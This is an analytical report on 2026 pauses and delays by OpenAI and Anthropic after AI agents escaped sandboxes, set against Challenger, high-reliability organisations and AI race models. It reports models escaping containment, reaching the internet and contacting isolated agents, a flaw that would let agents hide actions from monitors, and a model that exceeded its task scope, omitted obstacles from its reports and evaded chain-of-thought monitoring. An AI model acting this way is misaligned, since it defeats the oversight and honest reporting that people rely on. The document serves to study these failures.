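| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, announced 18 August | METR and Redwood studied the attack, not the restart |
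| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same attack, and concern about more capable models | Until 28 August | None published |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days, ending 1 October | METR and Redwood found flaws but had not verified the repairs |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Never released, with a successor after seven weeks | None published |
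| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features | The Critical cyber rating | From its launch in September | UK AISI and Apollo Research tested the model's alignment |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations | Signs that Claude had reached the internet | From 23 July, end date unclear | METR was due to review the transcripts |
| Anthropic: training of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | None published |

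The companies made all these decisions themselves, and no regulator ordered them to stop. Their announcements mostly credit the company as a whole, so outsiders rarely know who argued for or against a pause.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI said in August that it then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume, and moved safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, according to Fortune.

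Astra played no part in the attack, and its slowdown had a different trigger. OpenAI acted on 7 August under a rule for Critical capabilities that it had set out in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff could therefore argue for a delay without showing that Astra had harmed anyone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. However, OpenAI made the decision less than three weeks after discovering the attack, so it is unclear whether the threshold would have worked as well without a recent attack.

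OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but published no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The lost research time probably mattered more, because leading US companies are often only a few months ahead of one another.

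The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the attack warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI itself decided that the new safeguards were good enough for it to restart its largest run.

### The September pause and what changed before it ended

About three weeks after that restart, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident. It paused training of its most capable models again, and this time also stopped using them internally. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the pause lasted 11 days, which means it began on 20 September.

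Before resuming the work on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They used these to escape from sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access during frontier training, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut down runs.

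One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected the code in February without realising the error was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. OpenAI's search for weaknesses therefore also helped other companies.

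This response was much better than the incomplete repair of early July, because OpenAI looked for other routes before restarting. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route might still exist.

METR and Redwood gave another reason for caution on 22 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

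### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its tasks, as Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model described its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

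OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 is some of the best evidence that internal tests can stop a commercial product. No outsider had reported harm from the model, and OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic for business customers. OpenAI gave up sales and gave Anthropic a chance to catch up.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. These comparisons are with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still have been a large improvement on the model OpenAI shelved. Still, OpenAI released a model that was in some ways harder to oversee than the one it was already selling.

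Withholding a model from customers also does nothing about the risks of using it inside the company, as the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face attack had shown. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a widening gap between what the newest models could do and how well people could control them, based on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

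### Releasing a model without all its features

OpenAI took a less costly approach with GPT-6 Astra. It released the model in September but at first gave only a few testers access to its most advanced cyber features. It planned to extend access to more people doing defensive work through its Daybreak Blue programme. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which it had trained to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised.

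OpenAI warned that its safety checks could interrupt honest users' security work, and sometimes work with no obvious connection to security. In tests using jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still needed other safeguards to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. A company can probably sustain restrictions on part of a model for longer than a pause, because it can still sell the rest.

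### Anthropic's halts and its delay

Besides stopping its cyber evaluations in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post on alignment and security. It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by stopping this work.

Anthropic's public statements were less cautious. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic claimed its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models.

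On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, would start in January instead of November. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. He said that no incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the decision.

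Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Large technical projects often run late, and outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to train the model in November. But Anthropic gave up a lot by moving so many skilled people away from work on new models, which makes the safety explanation more believable.

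In July 2025, OpenAI had also delayed a model without a known incident prompting the delay. According to a report on the Russian site Rambler, Altman postponed the company's first open model in years for more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the model back once people had downloaded it. OpenAI released it less than four weeks later.

### What high-reliability organisations do differently

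Stopping after an incident is useful, but some organisations try to stop much earlier. A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and a nuclear power plant managed this. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later set out general principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001).

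One principle is preoccupation with failure, which means treating a small fault as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system. A sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* once reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted the ship's airborne planes to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day the sailor received a formal commendation in front of the crew, which showed the others that they could safely report their own mistakes.

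Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres also defer to expertise. They have strict hierarchies, but in busy periods the people who know most about a problem can make decisions, whatever their rank. When a controller has too many planes to handle, colleagues gather round to look for conflicts the controller might miss. Junior staff can also stop dangerous work. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can halt a landing by signalling that the deck is not clear.

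OpenAI has adopted some similar practices. In July 2026 it said it had earlier withdrawn a model built for long tasks after the model got round its safeguards. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed the situations in which the model had misbehaved, according to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*. OpenAI's August rule on serious alerts also makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, which was not the case in June.

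A written rule may not be enough if employees think an unnecessary pause will harm their careers. Good evidence that OpenAI's rule works would be cases in which junior staff stopped an expensive run, turned out to be wrong, and suffered no penalty.

The comparison has limits. Carrier crews and air traffic controllers repeat similar operations thousands of times, so they know what normal work looks like. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may fail in unfamiliar ways. Controllers can also keep planes on the ground when the system is overloaded without losing the traffic to a competitor.

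### Sagan's objection

The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned whether even the best organisations are as safe as they appear. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he studied the US nuclear command, which had strict discipline, plenty of money and many backup systems. It had never caused an accidental nuclear war, but Sagan found a long series of near misses.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, raised the alarm after he mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. A wiring fault at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them.

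Backup systems can also create new dangers. The US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In 1968 a bomber on this mission, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed a few miles from the base. Sagan argued that if the plane had hit the base, or a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack. OpenAI's package service was a similar weak point on a much smaller scale. It was meant to give agents software without giving them access to the open internet, but they used it to get that access.

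Sagan also found that military organisations had strong reasons to play down near misses, because reporting them invited blame. Their leaders could then learn the wrong lessons. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed good organisation could eliminate accidents. Near misses can also support either side of the argument, since the officer on the runway did stop the fighters.

By Sagan's argument, an AI company that goes a long time without a disaster may have been partly lucky. A company can also pause, repair its systems in good faith and still leave a serious weakness, as OpenAI did in August. OpenAI has been fairly open about its failures and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But Hugging Face had already made the July attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole episode secret.

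### Which conditions helped?

Most of the stops followed an incident that was already public or likely to become public. A visible incident makes a pause easier to defend to investors and staff, and makes continuing look reckless. Anthropic's November delay shows that a company can act without a new incident, though its leaders had spent four months dealing with earlier ones.

A named threshold helped with Astra, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 without announcing that the model had crossed one. In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop development whenever continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". That promise covers more dangers than a list of thresholds can, but it lets the company decide what is unacceptable.

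The authority to stop research mattered more consistently. In 2026 the people who ordered the pauses could halt whole categories of research. The OpenAI staff who saw warnings in May and June either lacked that power or did not use it.

There is weaker evidence that companies can slow down only if their rivals do too. OpenAI paused in August while Anthropic said it had no need to, and Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after OpenAI released a new model. Leading companies had endorsed "pacing" by August, but Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for limits on the most powerful systems until developers could reliably control them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) pointed out that his call did not commit any company to stop.

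Rivals may matter much more in a long pause. The training pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and a company with a lead of a few months can pause that long and still be ahead. Anthropic's reason for dropping its unilateral promise applies more strongly to longer pauses.

The companies also mostly paused for problems they knew how to work on. Engineers could repair a sandbox, add monitors or train a model to stay within its instructions, so managers could expect the pause to end. Nobody had a comparable fix for models that were getting better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 despite that problem, though it may have judged its other safeguards sufficient. The pauses are therefore little evidence of whether a company would stop for a danger that might take years to solve.

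### Late reactions or signs of learning?

Many of these measures arguably came late. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after its agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic searched its old transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure.

But the companies later acted on weaker signals than those OpenAI had not acted on in June. In August OpenAI slowed Astra because of what the model might be able to do, and in September it stopped its most capable models after an escape that it said it had contained. It then withheld GPT-6.1 because of internal tests. No new incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November. If these organisations had learned nothing, they would probably have waited for similar or worse harm each time before acting.

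The improvement may also reflect public pressure. All these decisions came within about four months, while journalists, politicians and the companies' own staff were watching. Both companies also had reasons to look responsible, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and OpenAI was raising money. Even so, the record suggests that both companies learned to a limited extent, because after a serious shock they became more willing to stop for weeks over problems they could repair. A similar pause after a year without a public incident would be stronger evidence, especially if outside evaluators confirmed, before training resumed, that the repairs had worked.

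## Why do the same failures recur?

The pauses of 2026 suggest that AI companies can learn from a serious shock. But NASA also made many changes after it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and it still lost *Columbia* in 2003 for similar organisational reasons. Some researchers think failures recur because of the way organisations handle information and risk. Others blame competition, the rewards for managers and staff, or the difficulty of the problem. The remedy depends on the cause. A better system for reporting warnings would not help a company that heard the warnings and went ahead because a rival was close behind.

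### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies have two features. "Interactive complexity" means their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. "Tight coupling" means one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to step in.

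One of Perrow's examples was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. As Barkett and colleagues describe, it began with a relief valve that stuck open. The instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, so the operators acted on a wrong picture of the reactor. Their training covered expected faults, but not this combination.

The attack on Hugging Face fits half of Perrow's theory. Agents used OpenAI's package service in ways the company had not intended, which is the kind of unplanned interaction he described. But the events were not tightly coupled, because staff had weeks to stop the tests after the first warning. The theory also doesn't explain failures that were simply decisions, such as OpenAI's refusal to give its Superalignment team more computing power.

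A complex, tightly coupled technology that ran for a very long time without a serious accident would be evidence against the theory. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations think they have found such technologies, though the near misses Sagan documented suggest that luck played a part. For AI, the theory would lose support if investigators kept tracing serious incidents to simple faults that staff had time to fix.

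### *Challenger* and the normalisation of deviance

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how both organisations came to accept more and more damage to the rings.

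| Date | New evidence | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–79 | Tests showed that the joint opened under pressure instead of closing, and NASA engineers called the design unacceptable | Kept the design |
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a ring in flight for the first time, by 0.053 inches | Did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | NASA managers accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup | Waived the rule that required a backup |
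| February 1984 | Gas eroded rings in two joints on one flight | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and that a ring would still seal with 0.095 |
| January 1985 | Soot got past the first ring on the coldest launch so far | Called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

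One safety check made the damage worse. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air into the joints, and higher test pressures blew more holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. NASA and Thiokol knew this but kept the higher pressure because it made the test more reliable.

On 27 January 1986 Thiokol engineers argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning because cold weather was forecast. Managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. Rings had suffered heat damage on all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 launches at 66°F (19°C) or above. The commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion. *Challenger* lifted off with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C) and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

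Vaughan, who developed the idea of normalisation of deviance from this case, concluded that the managers thought the launch was safe and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each review judged the latest damage against what earlier reviews had accepted, so the amount considered acceptable kept rising. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, agreed when a commissioner suggested that the criteria for flying had loosened as the damage increased.

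The danger was also harder to see at the time than it is in a table. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that some signals were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage often followed a worse one and engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Other signals were weak, because they came from unusual conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually damage became so routine that engineers took it to mean the boosters were working as predicted.

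Vaughan also found structural secrecy, in which the division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. She writes that everyone at NASA knew about the ring damage, but senior officials depended on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was. The commission's evidence suggests that some people did not even know about the damage, and the chief astronaut, John Young, called the joint "the secret seal".

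After the disaster, the commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but each space centre kept its own safety staff, who still relied on money from the programmes they oversaw. Budget cuts later reduced their numbers, and a run of successful flights restored the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank for years, and NASA had again come to treat a recurring fault as normal by the time a piece fatally damaged *Columbia*.

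NASA halted flights for clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with faults whose danger was ambiguous. AI companies may be following a similar pattern. OpenAI stopped work when agents escaped from their test environments, but it released two successive versions of Astra that were harder to monitor in some ways than the models before them. Two releases are too few to show drift, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to trust its other safeguards.

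The companies' behaviour after July 2026 fits normalisation less well, because they began to stop for weaker signals than ones they had previously ignored. If companies kept to their written limits through several years without a public incident, including when a new model exceeded one of those limits, that would count against the theory.

### Four mechanisms of drift

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms led NASA and other organisations to accept growing danger, and that all four already operate in AI companies.

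Production pressure is pressure from schedules, revenue and rivals to avoid work that slows a release. It can reverse the burden of proof. People at NASA once had to prove that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted a delay had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think that people who urge caution in AI companies now face the same demand. The reported cut in OpenAI's safety testing from months to days supports this view. OpenAI's August 2026 rule is evidence against it, because staff must now pause if they cannot show that a serious alert is false.

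A second mechanism is false assurance from past success, where people treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Each model a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder for staff to demand stricter checks on the next one, even if it is much more capable. This is plausible, but companies rarely publish the internal arguments behind a release, so outsiders have little direct evidence of it.

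The evidence of structural secrecy is better. Operators at Three Mile Island had become used to handling small faults without reporting them, so people who could have seen a pattern never got the information. Similarly, the OpenAI leaders who decided on repairs in early July 2026 did not know about the message board that other staff had seen.

Barkett and colleagues illustrate the erosion of independent oversight with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after faulty data from a single sensor caused software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis, and the agency's managers had overruled concerns raised by its own engineers. AI companies also write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, though "erosion" describes their case poorly because they never had a strong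 independent overseer. In late 2026 they gave outside evaluators more access.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but nobody has an equally clear measure of whether an AI system is becoming more dangerous. AI companies also employ many people who study the risks of AI, and are more aware of those risks than NASA or Boeing were of their own at a similar stage. Companies and governments may drift for different reasons, which the paper does not fully separate.

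A review of 33 studies found these mechanisms in every industry it covered, including aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. The mechanisms are therefore widespread, but we can't tell from the review how often they lead to disaster, because it covered research that was already applying the concept.

### Can anyone see drift before a disaster?

After an accident, investigators know which documents to look for. A safe organisation may also have worried engineers, waived rules and unexplained faults, but nobody searches its files for them. Barkett and colleagues accept that the full evidence for drift exists only after the failure. Their observations of AI companies are consistent with drift, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

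*Challenger* partly answers this objection. Thiokol had calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. When engineers measured 0.171 inches in June 1985, they could see without hindsight that the calculation was wrong. Managers attributed the result to an inadequate leak test and kept flying. In July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo that a similar failure in another joint could be fatal. Managers also already had the data for the temperature comparison that they failed to make on the night before the launch.

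An assessor could therefore look for drift by recording an organisation's limits in advance and checking how it responds when a result exceeds one. xAI would have raised concern under this test in 2025, when it dropped its draft cyber thresholds after Grok 4 exceeded them. But a limit can be too strict, and loosening one does not always lead to harm. To predict disasters from loosened limits, researchers would also have to count the companies that loosened them without an accident.

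### Why a sincere promise to pause may fail

Competition could produce the same failures even in companies with excellent internal communication. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause a dangerous project. The numbers below are made up, and higher is better for the company.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

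If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true of B. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Both companies may sincerely want the joint pause and promise to take part. The promise does not change the payoffs, so each still has a reason to break it. A also has to worry that B will break the promise for the same reason, which would leave A with nothing if A kept it.

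A penalty can solve the problem. If a regulator imposes a fine of 2 on any company that continues, continuing brings 2 instead of 4 when the rival pauses, and −1 instead of 1 when the rival continues. Pausing is then better in both cases.

Verification helps less if no regulator imposes a penalty. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) considers a case in which customers may discover that a developer ignored safety and refuse its products. Suppose a company that continues has a 50% chance of being caught this way, and gets nothing if it is. Continuing is then worth 2 on average against a rival that pauses, and 0.5 against one that continues. A company now does best by pausing if its rival pauses, but still does best by continuing if its rival continues, so each has to be fairly confident that the other will pause before it does so itself.

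Verification is more effective when companies face the choice repeatedly. Suppose two companies agree to pause, and each will resume permanently if it catches the other cheating. A company that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in every round before its rival notices, then 1 instead of 3 in every later round. If detection is quick, a company that cares about the future loses more than it gains by cheating. If detection takes years, the cheating company may build a decisive lead before it loses anything.

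Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its unilateral promise to pause fits this game closely. But competition is a weak excuse for Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because publishing a few pages about safety tests would hardly have slowed the company down.

### How careful would competing teams be?

Companies can also choose how many precautions to take while they continue. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. They use five quantities:

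- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum.
- *μ* is that maximum. When it is high, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.
- *s* is a team's level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not mind if a rival succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

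A team's score is *c* − *s*, so more precautions lower it. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

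*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
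|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A leading team that can see a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up. But when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak team that skimps on safety is less likely to win.

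These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that one winner takes the whole prize, every team feels the same enmity, precautions always slow a team down, and each team chooses its level of safety once. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that a team may need some safety to build an AI that works in the real world. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra supports this objection, because a model that exceeds the scope of its tasks is also a worse product.

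*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, both race. When it is high, each has a selfish reason to hold back, so permanent racing is no longer stable. In between, they could either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.

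This result weakens the claim that competition always defeats caution, because the pause game assumed that if both companies continue, each still gets 1. If continuing would probably ruin both, the dilemma can disappear, but only if the companies recognise the danger. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also count only lost profits, so they ignore most of the harm to everyone else. Faster safety research helps, but in this model a race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

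Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. But Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals makes teams less careful. The findings differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to enforce an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's model is therefore the better guide for companies trying to keep a joint pause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, so a race may also destroy the openness that companies would need to end it.

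Competition does not explain failures in organisations that were not racing rivals, such as the Future of Humanity Institute's conflict with Oxford. It would be a less convincing explanation of companies' behaviour if a company with a secure lead of several years cut safety work as readily as its closest rivals, or if one paused development for a year while equally capable rivals continued.

### What managers can measure

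A company can compare its models' test scores with its rivals' and count its revenue every day, but it has no agreed measure of safety. When no accident happens, managers cannot easily tell whether the safety team prevented one or there was never any danger. A manager who must divide computing power between two teams may therefore favour the one with results to show, even if they are not hostile to safety.

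This problem may get worse as AI improves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "measurability gap" between what AI systems can do and what people can check, and argues that an arms race widens this gap because anyone who slows down for safety falls behind their opponents.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex fits this explanation because OpenAI and its critics had no agreed way to measure whether the model could work alone for long periods. The decline in chain-of-thought monitoring fits less well because OpenAI measured the problem and still released GPT-6.2 Astra.

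If measurement is the main obstacle, we would expect companies to become more careful once they agree on a good safety test. This explanation would be wrong if they kept releasing models with poor scores as readily as before. A test could also make matters worse if companies trained their models to pass it without making them safer.

### Who gains from a release?

Staff and investors often own shares in AI companies, and a successful release can make those shares more valuable. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares and a long delay would reduce their value by 10%. The delay would cost that employee $200,000, while the benefit of avoiding an accident would be shared among millions of people. This can influence even employees who are neither greedy nor dishonest, because people find it easier to believe that a model is safe when they would lose money if it were not.

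During OpenAI's board crisis in November 2023, many employees stood to lose a lucrative share sale if Altman did not return, though they also had other reasons to want him back.

Share ownership cannot explain every failure. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with no shares, and its tests also put outsiders at risk. Owning shares can even make people more careful, because a serious accident would reduce the shares' value. But an accident could do far more damage to other people than shareholders could lose, because they can lose only what they own.

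Researchers could test this explanation by asking employees whether they would support particular delays, then comparing those who own many shares with those who own few. If both groups gave similar answers, financial interest would be a poor explanation. The survey would have to include former employees, since those most worried about safety may already have resigned.

### Is the problem too hard for any organisation?

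Better management, cooperation and incentives would not be enough if nobody can make advanced AI safe in the time available. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI as saying that it does not believe the industry has "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. This admission goes against OpenAI's interest in appearing to have the problem under control, though it also supports the company's case for common rules.

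Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that some misbehaviour comes from the way developers build language models. The models learn from human writing, which contains blackmail, threats and one-sided bargains as well as kindness. Training on people's preferences makes cooperative behaviour more likely but doesn't remove the other patterns. A model may return to them in an unfamiliar situation with high stakes and few options, much as people under stress sometimes ignore rules they know well.

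Sornette and colleagues conclude that developers cannot eliminate such behaviour by adding constraints, though they consider constraints essential for reducing risk. If they are right, even a very careful company would sometimes release a model that misbehaved. They do not show that the remaining risk must be catastrophic, or that every other way of building AI would share it.

Technical difficulty is a good explanation for the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders, since Google DeepMind's team did that work well. But it is a bad explanation for OpenAI's failure to stop its tests in June 2026, because stopping them required no scientific discovery.

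Competition may also make a hard problem impossible, because some problems can be solved in ten years but not in one. MIRI's failed research programme provides some evidence of how much time matters. Its researchers had about three years, with no product to sell and no investors to please, and still made too little progress. But they were trying to replace the usual methods of building AI, which may be harder than making those methods safe. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers made much faster progress, but only on faults people could already measure.

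A fairer test would give a well-run team several years, plenty of computing power and no release date to work on a fault that is hard to measure, such as a model hiding its aims. If the team succeeded, companies that had failed on a shorter schedule would have much less reason to blame the difficulty of the problem.

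## How have governments responded to warnings about advanced AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI want common rules for AI companies, but only governments can make such rules binding. Researchers, company leaders and staff have warned governments about advanced AI since 2023, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations.

Government responses differ in speed and in whether ignoring them carries a penalty. A quick response doesn't prove that a warning caused it, since governments often had plans already. The European Commission, for example, proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, two years before the best-known warnings.

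### The warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if developers refused, but no government did.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement proposed no policy, so governments could agree with it without committing to anything.

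The White House announced the first voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which had legal force. Developers had to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and share the results of their safety tests. But most of the order instructed federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies it as applying mainly to the government.

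Two days later the UK opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but it did not oblige them to do anything. The UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had argued the week before that governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

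The UK and the US responded by setting up institutes to study advanced AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the US institute tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in testing.

### Vetoes, repeals and postponements

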